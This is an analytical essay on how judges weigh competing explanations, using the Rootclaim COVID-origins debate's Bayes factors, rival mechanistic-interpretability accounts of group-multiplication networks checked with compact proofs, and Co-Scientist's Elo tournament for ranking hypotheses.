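|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, given Wuhan | L 80 | L 4.4 | L 128 | L 165 | L 16 | L 5 |
| First known cases at the market | A 2 | A 4,000 | A 2,000 | A 1,000 | A 500 | A 333 |
| New 12-letter insertion | L 20 | L 5 | L 20 | L 25 | L 50 | L 24 |
| Odd form of the furin site | A 4 | A 2,000 | even | A 59 | A 4 | A 7 |
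| Rare spelling of the site | L 5 | L 2 | even | L 10 | L 2 | L 7 |
| Everything else | A 2 | A 3 × 10¹⁵ | A 1,700 | A 200 | A 13 | A 9 |
| **Final odds** | **L 533** | **A 5 × 10²⁰** | **A 1,302** | **A 285** | **A 17** | **A 25** |

Even Miller's starting odds favour a leak. They already account for the coincidence that the outbreak began in the institute's city. In setting them, Miller also assumes that the institute was working on a virus of this kind, and a later entry corrects for that assumption.

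Miller began his case on the market by noting that about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there as vendors. If a leak could surface anywhere, the chance that the first known patient would be a vendor was therefore about 1 in 10,000. (The table uses a lower figure, 4,000.) Wilf objected that the Bayes factor also depends on the probability that an outbreak from animals would first appear at this market, which he put below 10% and later below 3%. At 3%, the factor drops from 10,000 to 300.

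Wilf also denied that the market was a random location, because it had 10,000 visitors a day, poor ventilation and cold, wet surfaces. While China was otherwise free of the virus, several new outbreaks were found at seafood markets, including a large one at Xinfadi market in Beijing, and nobody thinks wild animals caused those. Miller answered that infected frozen fish had started the Beijing outbreak, and that the virus spread through the Huanan market at its ordinary rate, with cases doubling about every three and a half days. Alexander began with 10,000, divided it by four because the virus could also have spilled over from animals at other places in Wuhan, then by five out of respect for Wilf's confidence, which left 500.

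The furin site takes up three rows because the debaters drew opposite conclusions from its details. Everyone counted the insertion in favour of a leak. But Miller argued that no engineer would have chosen this version, because virologists had a standard one and would have expected this one to work poorly. Deigin replied that researchers might have wanted to test unusual sites. He also pointed out that two of the site's amino acids are encoded in a way that is common in animals but rare in viruses, which he thought a human engineer would be more likely to use. Multiplied together, Miller's figures for the three rows favour an animal origin by 200 to 1, while everyone else's favour a leak by between 4 to 1 and 25 to 1.

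The figures for the insertion in Alexander's essay are inconsistent. He gives Wilf's factor as 20 in one place and 30 in another. He also gives Miller's as 50 and says that this made it look as though Wilf had already conceded the point, but in the table Miller's factor is 5 and only Alexander's is 50.

### An extreme figure against a softened one

Wilf had a general objection to figures like 1 in 10,000, which is that the argument behind them may be wrong. He gave the example of a prosecutor who says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene. Laboratories mix up samples and people plant evidence far more often than that, so the real chance that an innocent suspect will match is much higher. Put as a formula:

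probability of the evidence = (chance the argument is sound × probability if it is) + (chance it is wrong × probability if it is)

Suppose that Miller's argument about the market has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a leak would have had a 1 in 10 chance of surfacing there. Then the overall probability of a leak surfacing at the market is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 1 in 200. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so making the original count more precise would hardly change it.

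Wilf said he could have argued that the furin site had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he offered a factor of 20 to allow for error. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he complains that Miller made no such allowance, so each point Miller won moved the total much further than each point Wilf won. He also says that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, they used "some average of the two", which favoured Miller.

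The table supports part of this. Because odds multiply, the midpoint between Miller's 4,000 and Wilf's 2 for the market is their geometric mean, about 89. The judges used 2,000 and 1,000, which suggests they largely accepted Miller's argument rather than averaging the two sides. For the insertion, Stansifer used Wilf's figure of 20, and Van Treuren used slightly more. Only some entries look like averages, such as Van Treuren's 59 for the odd form of the site, where the midpoint is again 89.

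But Wilf's own caution could have hurt his case even without averaging. If the judges had put a million in the row for the insertion and changed nothing else, Stansifer's final odds would have favoured a leak by 38 to 1, and Van Treuren's by 140 to 1. With 10,000 in that row, Stansifer's odds would have favoured animals by 2.6 to 1, and Van Treuren's would have favoured a leak by 1.4 to 1. A judge who combines one side's unadjusted figures with figures the other side has already made more cautious can get the wrong total even if the arithmetic is correct.

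A million may still be the wrong figure. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* (2024) shows how much the figure depends on which viruses someone compares. None of the 800 or so other known viruses in the same subgroup has a furin site, which suggests a factor in the hundreds. But about half of the viruses in the wider family of betacoronaviruses seem to have one, which suggests a factor of 2. The post rejects both figures. A virus that caused a pandemic is not a random member of its subgroup, and it is likely to have some rare feature that helps it infect people.

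Wilf was right that the verdict depended on the market evidence. If the four people other than the debaters had used his factor of 2 for it, three of their totals would have favoured a lab leak, and Stansifer's would have favoured an animal origin by only 1.3 to 1. But Wilf needed the market evidence to be almost worthless. With a factor of 100, a fortieth of Miller's, all four totals would still have favoured an animal origin, by between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1.

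A judge can also discount extreme figures too much. Alexander imagines listing 100 ways in which the sun might fail to rise tomorrow. If the judge can't be more than 99% sure that each won't happen, the chance of a sunrise is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Very strong evidence is also sometimes ordinary. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of 100 million to one is right to believe it once the cheque clears. A fixed cap on confidence therefore won't work, and the judge has to ask how often arguments of this particular kind turn out to be wrong. Even without knowing that, the judge can insist that both sides state their raw figure and their allowance for error separately.

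Miller also objected to the comparison. Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), explains that Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a leak during the debate, as an example of where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller responded with extreme odds of his own, partly as a joke. Alexander later replaced Wilf's numbers with the adjusted ones at Wilf's request but left Miller's unchanged, and he apologised for making one side look reasonable and the other absurd. Miller had described himself as "90%+" convinced, which is far less certain than odds of 10²⁰ to 1 imply.

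### Counting the same surprise twice

Miller reached his most extreme figure, 1 in 5 × 10²⁵, by multiplying about twenty steps on a slide. (His column in the table, which uses a slightly different set of entries, comes to 5 × 10²⁰.) Long chains easily produce tiny numbers. Twenty steps with a probability of one half each multiply to about one in a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

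Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps happened. Alexander illustrates this with the furin site. Perhaps there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose such a poor site, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would put an extra building block in front of it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But engineers who chose one odd feature may have been testing odd features on purpose. If that raises the chance of the second to 1 in 2, the combined probability is 1 in 20, ten times as high.

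*On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning* gives a purer example. Someone shuffles a pack of cards and finds mostly hearts and spades in the top half. The bottom half must then be mostly clubs and diamonds, so it would be silly to count that as a further coincidence. The post also builds a deliberately bad argument for animal origin. It puts the chance of a leak first appearing at the market at 1 in 1,000, notes that the virus may have jumped to people there twice, and squares the figure to get one in a million. Its author expects nobody to take this argument seriously and uses it to show how easy it is to produce a huge factor.

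Debaters can also go wrong by treating a family of explanations as one. Gelman (2025), in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?*, says the main difficulty is the likelihoods, because "lab leak" and its rival are both "composite hypotheses" and because someone has to choose what counts as data. Gelman, a statistician, had not studied the biology and declined to say who was right. A leak might involve an engineered virus or a natural one that researchers had collected. Many of Miller's steps concern the difficulty of engineering, so they count only against the engineered version. If the natural version makes up even 1% of the leak hypothesis's probability, those steps together can't reduce that probability by more than a factor of 100. The insertion also doesn't support the natural version, so a debater for the leak can't combine the strengths of both versions.

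People can assign very different likelihoods to the early cases. In the paper that Gelman was asked about, the economist Andrew Levin multiplied four Bayes factors to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. Two of the factors, 27 and 12, came from the pattern of early cases away from the market and among its vendors. Together they favour a leak by 324 to 1, whereas both Rootclaim judges thought the first cases at the market favoured an animal origin by at least 1,000 to 1.

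### Strong evidence on both sides

Halfway through the debate, Wilf made a point that Alexander found persuasive. Suppose someone accepts that the market evidence favors an animal origin by 10,000 to 1 and that the furin site favors a lab leak by 10,000 to 1. Whichever explanation is true, a 1 in 10,000 fluke must have produced the evidence for the other. A mistake in the analysis is more likely than such a fluke. Alexander lowered some of his own figures as a result.

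How much to lower them depends on how many chances there were for a fluke. If a virus has fifty separate features and each has a 1 in 50 chance of looking remarkable, the chance that at least one will is about 64%, so someone who searches all fifty and reports the best one has found very little. Alexander thinks this discount shouldn't apply to the furin site, because people suspected a leak before anyone noticed the site. That seems only half right. The suspicion came first, but nobody had written down which features would count as confirming it, and a different oddity in the genome might have served as well. DEFUSE is the better answer to the charge of searching, since it named furin sites before the pandemic. Earlier warnings also help Miller's argument about the market. Wilf claimed that nobody had identified markets as a special danger beforehand, but Alexander found papers from 2004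 and 2006 that did.

### How far apart the estimates were

The six estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, from Wilf's total to Miller's. Alexander reports that the range is about seven orders of magnitude without Miller, and a factor of 50 among the four people who weren't debating. The odds in his table instead give just under six orders of magnitude and a factor of 77.

Most of the spread of 23 orders of magnitude comes from a column that its author didn't mean literally, so the smaller figures are a better guide to how reliably people can make these estimates. Four careful people who had heard the same arguments agreed on the winner, but their estimates of the strength of the case differed by a factor of at least 50. They could still agree because all their estimates were far from even odds and favored the same side. In a closer dispute, a factor of 16 is enough to turn 80% confidence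 in one answer into 80% confidence in the other.

The same people often reached similar totals while disagreeing about the parts. Alexander and Filan reached totals of 17 and 25, but Filan gave no weight to several entries that Alexander counted, and he treated the insertion as about half as strong as Alexander did. Van Treuren multiplied by 10 in favour of a leak because there were no early outbreaks in other cities, while Stansifer and Alexander ignored the lack of such outbreaks. A shared verdict is therefore weak evidence that judges are using the same weights.

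Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in his method, give them hard questions and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Wilf replied that this wouldn't convince a wide audience. The test would still be worth running, because consistency is one requirement for scoring a trade-off. If the five disagreed, that would show that the method leaves its users to choose the weights. Agreement wouldn't prove their answers true, since five people can learn the same mistake.

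The argument over the calculation has not ended either. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman goes through Alexander's reasoning line by line and argues that Alexander got the Bayesian argument wrong. Weissman's own analysis favours a leak.

### Details against the overall inference

Wilf also complained about Miller himself, who seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins". But he thought getting the inference right mattered more than winning arguments about single items, and that the judges had lost sight of the larger picture.

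Alexander has some sympathy with this and offers a hypothetical case. One debater says that aliens wouldn't cross space to circle a few fields in Kansas and leave. The other produces a sober, honest witness to a flying saucer and refutes every suggestion that he was drunk. The second debater wins the exchange about the witness but doesn't make aliens any more plausible, so a judge who scored the debate by counting exchanges would get it wrong.

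He answers that Wilf never set out an overall argument of this kind. Both sides relied on the same sort of evidence, but Miller's held up under questioning and Wilf's often did not. For example, Wilf cited 92 possible cases from before the market outbreak. They came from a World Health Organization search for early patients, whose investigators had reviewed and rejected all 92. Wilf also cited a Mr Chen, who had no link to the market and was supposed to have fallen ill on 8 December. Miller said Chen had gone to hospital that day with a dental problem and caught the virus about a week later. Wilf questioned the source for this, and added that whoever infected Chen must have caught the virus before he did.

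Some of these exchanges did narrow what the overall story could be, as debate is meant to do. Wilf's explanation needed the virus to spread quietly before it reached the market. Miller pointed out that if cases double every three and a half days, a start four weeks earlier means eight more doublings, and so 256 times as many patients by January. Hospitals saw nothing like that. Wilf could reply that the virus may have spread more slowly at first, but he then had to defend a specific claim that a judge could examine.

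The complaint has more force on points that no checkable detail could settle. A judge can't work out from facts about Mr Chen how surprising it is for a leak to surface at a market, and that number mattered more than any other. A debater who keeps winning on checkable points may also get the benefit of the doubt on a point that nobody can check, much as Holyoak and Simon's participants let a finding on one question change their answers to unrelated ones. The written verdicts don't show whether this happened, and the prediction markets are weak evidence at best. Bettors on who would win began at 70–30 for Wilf and moved to favour Miller as the videos came out, but in a separate, larger market on whether the virus had leaked, the probability fell only from about 70% to 60%. Bettors may have thought Miller was the better debater but not right, or most people in the larger market may never have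 watched the videos.

Wilf now wants written debates, in which memory and quick thinking matter less, and more chances to learn what the judges are thinking during the debate. Alexander supports both changes but doubts that they would have altered this result. Neither change would show how much of Miller's win came from his ability and how much from the strength of his case. To find out, a debater as well prepared as Miller would have to defend the lab-leak hypothesis before new judges. Wilf offered to debate the question again, but Miller declined.

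## Two incompatible explanations of one neural network

Researchers can run a small neural network on every possible input and read every number inside it, whereas nobody can rerun the Wuhan outbreak. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from those numbers what procedure a network follows. Two teams in the field studied the same kind of network and still published explanations that contradict each other. A third team then tested the explanations by measuring their fit and simplicity in figures a judge can check.

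### The task

The network learns to combine the elements of a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Each operation can also be undone by an operation in the set. For example, the ways of rearranging a row of cards form a group. If the cards start as ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, the same result as moving the first card to the end. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters.

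Three cards have 6 possible rearrangements, and five cards have 120. In the five-card version, the network receives two of the 120 and has to output the one rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the two in order. There are 14,400 such questions. The input identifies each rearrangement only by an arbitrary label, like a number from 1 to 120, and never mentions cards. The network trains on some of the questions and usually memorises those answers long before it starts answering new questions correctly.

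The network has one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron stores a number for every possible first rearrangement and another for every possible second one. It adds the two numbers that apply and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network converts these outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers and picks the answer with the highest score.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with matrices, which are grids of numbers. On their account, it takes three steps:

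1. It looks up a matrix for each of the two rearrangements.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement.
3. It scores each possible answer by multiplying the combined matrix by the one that undoes that answer, and then adding up the numbers on the diagonal of the result.

With the most obvious matrices for five cards, the total in step 3 is the number of cards that end up where they started. The right answer scores 5 because undoing it puts all five cards back, while a wrong answer scores at most 3 because undoing it leaves at least two cards out of place. The network itself mainly used slightly smaller matrices, which make every total one lower.

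Using two kinds of matrix, this procedure predicted scores that accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's real scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the combined matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activity. When they deleted the part of that activity matching the main combined matrix, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the parts their account treats as noise did not increase the loss.

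In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. They concluded that most neurons check simple facts, such as whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset.

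In an example adapted from theirs, a neuron gives the five places the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. For the first rearrangement, it stores the code of the place that card 1 moves to. For the second, it stores the negative of the code of the place whose card moves to place 5.

| First rearrangement moves card 1 to | Second moves to place 5 the card in | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 3 | Place 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
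| Place 2 | Place 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Place 4 | Place 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 |

In the first row, card 1 reaches place 5 and the codes cancel. In the second row, it ends up elsewhere, and the neuron's output counts against every answer that would put it in place 5. In the third row, it also ends up elsewhere, but the sum is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, the network can rule out every answer but one.

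Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. More than 99% of the neurons showed some tendency to store the same number for every rearrangement in a coset, and most of these did so almost exactly. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. The researchers also altered the networks to test whether the codes work by cancelling. If they do, reversing the signs of both stored numbers should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed.

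Much of the evidence for the matrices fits both accounts equally well. Applying the right answer to the deck and then undoing a possible answer returns a card to its starting place exactly when both answers send that card to the same place. A network that counts matching places therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this, and added that only their account predicts the repeated numbers within cosets. In Kuhn's terms, they claimed that their account had equal fit and greater scope.

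### What both teams had missed

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tests of the coset account were easier to pass than they looked. The researchers repeated the tests on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group can't be divided into useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of those networks. Every test still gave a result in the same direction as before. For instance, reversing both signs did no harm, and reversing one cut accuracy to 0%. The Bayes factor of such results may therefore be close to 1, so a judge should give them little weight.

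Wu and colleagues then found further structure in the card networks. Three cards can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that each rearrangement corresponds to rotating or flipping the triangle, which a matrix can describe. With five cards, the triangle becomes five points in four-dimensional space, all the same distance apart. A neuron's stored numbers are, up to scale and sign, the positions of these points when projected at right angles onto a line through the space. The codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 could be one such set of positions.

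Both earlier findings follow from this. The stored numbers come from matrices because matrices move the points. They repeat within a coset because every rearrangement that moves a point to the same place gives it the same shadow. The unified account also explains how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account did in full. Each of the 25 pairs of points has at least one neuron, and all of these neurons use the same line, so an ideal network of this kind gets every question right by the same margin.

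The unified account also explains why networks learn some kinds of matrix more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler kinds more often, and had measured simplicity by the matrices' size. But networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another 4 × 4 kind. On the unified account, the more common kind needs only 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. Ranking all the kinds by their number of points matches how often networks learn them. The evidence therefore favoured number of points over size as the measure of simplicity, which supports Norton's view that the choice of measure depends on facts about the subject.

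Van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot would have applied to a debate between the original two accounts. Each account described something real about the neurons, but the better explanation was neither of them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by trying every input, but someone who understands how it works should be able to prove nearly as much with less calculation. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to guarantee a minimum accuracy. The method measures the explanation's fit by how tight the guarantee is, meaning how close the minimum is to the true accuracy, and its simplicity by how little calculation it takes to check the proof.

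Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 networks that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. These are their averages for four of the proofs:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 17 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

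For the card networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, for example, and the differences can take away at most 7, the real network must get that question right. The unified account makes step 2 cheap, because the margin is the same for all 14,400 questions and one calculation covers them all. Wu and colleagues trained 100 five-card networks and obtained these results:

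| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Cost grows with the group's size |
|---|---|---|
| Try every question | 100% | cubed |
| Coset account | 0% | squared |
| Unified account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | squared |
| Unified account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | squared |

Trying every question took 2.20 seconds on average, and the unified proof took 0.75 seconds. The unified account is clearly better than the coset account, whose proof needs compute that grows at the same rate. In every network, the coset proof guaranteed no more than 0%, which is true without any proof. Wu and colleagues also report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone, since it doesn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication. But no proof is best on both measures, because trying every question gives a tighter guarantee and the unified proof takes less compute.

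The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that in many of the failures, the neurons didn't share a single line or some pairs of points had no neuron. All 100 networks had the features that the first two teams described, so checking for those features alone could not have revealed the difference. The account covers other groups less well. It failed to describe 48% of the networks trained on four cards and 78% of those trained on the 60 five-card rearrangements that take an even number of swaps.

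A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. Turning a verbal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues concede that their version of the coset proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They also wrote the proofs for both explanations. In a debate, each debater should write the proof for their own explanation, since they have the strongest reason to make it good.

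### Three measures of simplicity and one formula

Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their framework of explanatory virtues with this dispute, as an example of what happens when researchers have no agreed way to choose between explanations. They distinguish three measures of simplicity:

- Parsimony is the number of things an explanation says exist.
- Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, given what the reader already knows.
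- Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

It isn't obvious how to apply parsimony to the card networks, because someone could count neurons, points or groups of neurons. The coset account is probably more concise. Its proof labels each neuron with just a subgroup and one element of the group, while the unified proof needs a kind of matrix, a set of points, two vectors and a coefficient. The computation needed to check the proofs is a further measure, and it grows at the same rate for both. So a debater for the coset account could truthfully call it simpler, and the judge would have to ask which kind of simplicity they meant.

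Researchers can sometimes justify their choice of measure by its results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features people can interpret. Researchers usually prefer explanations that use few features at once, a form of parsimony. Measuring conciseness instead solved several problems, including a tendency to split one feature into many.

The framework also has a formula for the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary:

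hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the evidence, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to state and gives the evidence a probability of 1 in 2²⁰. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −20 − 100 = −120. Adding an exception that makes the evidence 256 times as probable gains 8 points but loses one point for each bit needed to state it. If the exception takes 5 bits, the score rises to −117, so the original was easy to vary. If it takes 10 bits, the score falls to −122, so this edit doesn't show that the original is easy to vary.

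The formula becomes a scoring rule only after someone chooses a measure of complexity, k, and that choice amounts to choosing the weight. Each extra bit of complexity has to at least double the probability of the evidence, but the formula works with any measure, and changing the measure can reverse the result. AIC and BIC ranked the two curves differently, and the formula can reproduce either ranking. With natural logarithms, it ranks the complex curve higher, as AIC does, if k is the number of parameters. If each parameter instead adds half the logarithm of the number of data points to k, it ranks the simple curve higher, as BIC does.

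The definition also compares an explanation only with its close variants, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary if each is better than anything similar to it. A judge could compare their scores directly, but the definition doesn't include that comparison.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation must be testable and describe a chain of causes to count as valid in this field. Among valid explanations, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. This ranking helps when one of these three conflicts with a lesser virtue, but it doesn't settle a conflict between simplicity and fruitfulness, or show whether a large gain in accuracy outweighs a small loss of simplicity. For accuracy and simplicity, they recommend looking for explanations that can't be improved on one without getting worse on the other. That rules out the coset proof,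 but not the unified proof or trying every question. The framework therefore provides measurements and a rough order of importance, but not weights. Zukerman doesn't provide weights either, and notes that people may set the importance of each criterion "empirically or subjectively".

They rate compact proofs highly because the method measures accuracy and simplicity directly. That is a good reason, but the endorsement isn't independent, because Jaburi co-wrote the comparison of the card networks.

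### What a judge gains from a checkable proof

Suppose two debaters disagree about how a card network works, and each must submit an explanation with a proof. The judge runs both proofs to see what accuracy each guarantees and how much computation it takes to check. If the proof method is sound, a false explanation can't produce a guarantee higher than the true accuracy. Neither figure changes if a debater uses every turn to argue for simplicity, so the judge doesn't have to rely on the debaters' claims to estimate fit or the computation needed for checking. A failed proof can also reveal a gap that the debater hadn't noticed.

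The judge still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a proof that takes less computation to check. In the table for the largest-number networks, moving from the second proof to the third cuts the computation by a factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. An organiser could settle this with a limit on checking time. With a limit of one second, the unified account would win for the card networks. With a limit of three seconds, trying every question would win, although it explains nothing. Because the limit determines how accuracy is traded against computation, the organiser should be able to defend it and should set it before seeing the proofs.

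A debater's skill can still affect the result. The algebraic trick in the same table doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation, so a debater who knows it could beat one who doesn't, even if their explanations are equally good. The measured computation also leaves out the work of finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran an unreliable step of their search several times for each network and kept the result with the best guarantee.

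Someone also has to choose what to prove. The unified account gives good guarantees of accuracy, but when Wu and colleagues tried to adapt the proof to the network's loss, which also reflects how confident its answers are, they got no useful guarantee. A debater could reasonably object to being judged on accuracy if the dispute was about confidence.

### Larger networks

Researchers can't yet produce useful compact proofs for large language models. A major obstacle, identified by Gross and colleagues, is that every explanation leaves small errors, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Over several steps, the worst-case error can grow until the guarantee is worthless, even if the real errors stay small.

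Until recently, someone also had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that could replace this work. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network with a single list of features. The recipe gives meaningful guarantees for single layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features often act on the same neuron. With a crosscoder trained to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% before.

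Other work offers guarantees about narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides guarantees about circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, but relies on checking programs that still work poorly on the most advanced models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take findings about which words a model attends to in a single input and extend them to a range of similar inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most methods for finding circuits explain only one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that researchers often find it hard to tell whether a mechanism they have found is the only one at work.

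Explanations of language models also usually describe a simpler stand-in network that imitates part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much such explanations change when the input is reworded. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence concerned growing a pathogen, but after a small paraphrase they concerned workplace culture. Across five families of models, they looked for the single-word synonym that changed the 20 strongest features most. The average overlap between the old and new features was between 0.37 and 0.79, where 1 means no change. Some of this change comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of these paraphrases.

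After Ladner and Althoff retrained one stand-in, the largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, but still only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. A debater who chooses the wording of the test sentence may therefore also be choosing which explanation it seems to support, so a judge should ask to see the features for several paraphrases.

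## Co-Scientist and other systems that rank hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a research assistant built on the company's Gemini models. A biologist types in a research goal, and the system produces more hypotheses than a laboratory could test, so it has to rank them. Most scientific hypotheses don't come with a proof that a judge can run, so a language model compares them in pairs. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. They used Gemini 2.0, which newer models have long overtaken, but they published their prompts, so anyone can read the judging model's instructions.

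### How Co-Scientist compares two hypotheses

Each new hypothesis first goes through several reviews by a reviewing agent, which is the same model with its own instructions. The agent looks for obvious flaws, searches the literature, and breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one. One of its reviews comes close to inference to the best explanation. The agent lists findings from a published article and checks each against the question "would we see this observation if the hypothesis was true". A finding that was expected anyway earns the hypothesis no credit, just as a Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. However, the review produces a label, such as "missing piece" or "disproved", rather than a number.

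The hypothesis then enters a tournament. In each match, a ranking agent reads two hypotheses with their reviews and picks the better one. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single response. For top-ranked ones, it first writes a discussion among imaginary experts, usually three to five turns long and at most ten, and then names the winner. The tournament pairs similar hypotheses more often and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones.

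Gottweis and colleagues call this a scientific debate, but it differs from the method Irving and colleagues proposed. One model writes every expert's lines and gives the verdict, so no participant gains by exposing a weakness the others missed. In Gottweis and colleagues' outline of the program, one scientist defends each hypothesis, but the prompt describes a panel with no initial preference.

The prompt lists criteria for the panel to consider but gives them no weights. They are each hypothesis's "potential for correctness/validity", its usefulness, its level of detail, its "novelty and originality" and its "desirability for implementation". The prompt also has a space for the scientist's own preferences. In the published example, the scientist's request becomes a call for a correct, novel and feasible hypothesis with a detailed account of the mechanism, again without weights. The panel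 has no instruction for choosing between a hypothesis that is more likely to be correct and one that is more novel. The prompt's list also omits simplicity and scope, two of Kuhn's five criteria. Another agent does simplify hypotheses, but it does so to make them easier to test.

One of the published examples contains a conflict between virtues. The goal was to explain ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Co-Scientist proposed that stress chemically alters two proteins in the gateway to the cell's nucleus, which then trap a third protein there. Its write-up presents this narrow focus as a strength because it gives experimenters a concrete place to start. The reviewing agent listed the same focus as a weakness because it might cause researchers to overlook other factors. A panel could reasonably agree with either assessment, depending on how much it valued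 testability compared with scope.

### From verdicts to ratings

Co-Scientist turns the results of its matches into ratings with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. After a match between A and B, A's rating changes as follows:

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A's new rating = A's old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

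The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one match can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, a common choice in chess, and a new hypothesis rated 1200 plays one rated 1400. Its expected result is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, so it rises to 1224 and its opponent falls to 1376. If it loses, it drops about 8 points, to 1192, because its expected result was already low.

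The rating formula uses only which hypothesis won each match. Suppose a safe hypothesis and a daring one, both rated 1200, meet twice. In the first match the panel emphasizes correctness and picks the safe one, and in the second it emphasizes novelty and picks the daring one. The safe hypothesis finishes at 1198.5 and the daring one at 1201.5. These ratings make the hypotheses look about equally good, but the winner changed because the panel emphasized a different criterion.

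Ratings also hide the cycles that Okasha worried about. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all starting from 1200, the three finish within about 2.3 points of each other. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations and cite a study of how such cycles affect its ratings. Even if the judge is consistent, a rating of 1400 doesn't show whether the judge favored a hypothesis for being sound, original or thoroughly written up. The transcripts contain the judge's reasons, but someone would have to read hundreds of them to work out how much weight each quality received.

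A separate agent in Co-Scientist searches the transcripts for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. In one illustration, 90% of reviews mention that a proposed drug might not reach the brain, and this feedback ensures that every later review covers the problem. Later reviews are therefore more consistent with each other, but hypotheses from early in the run were rated under a slightly different standard.

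### Whether higher ratings mean better answers

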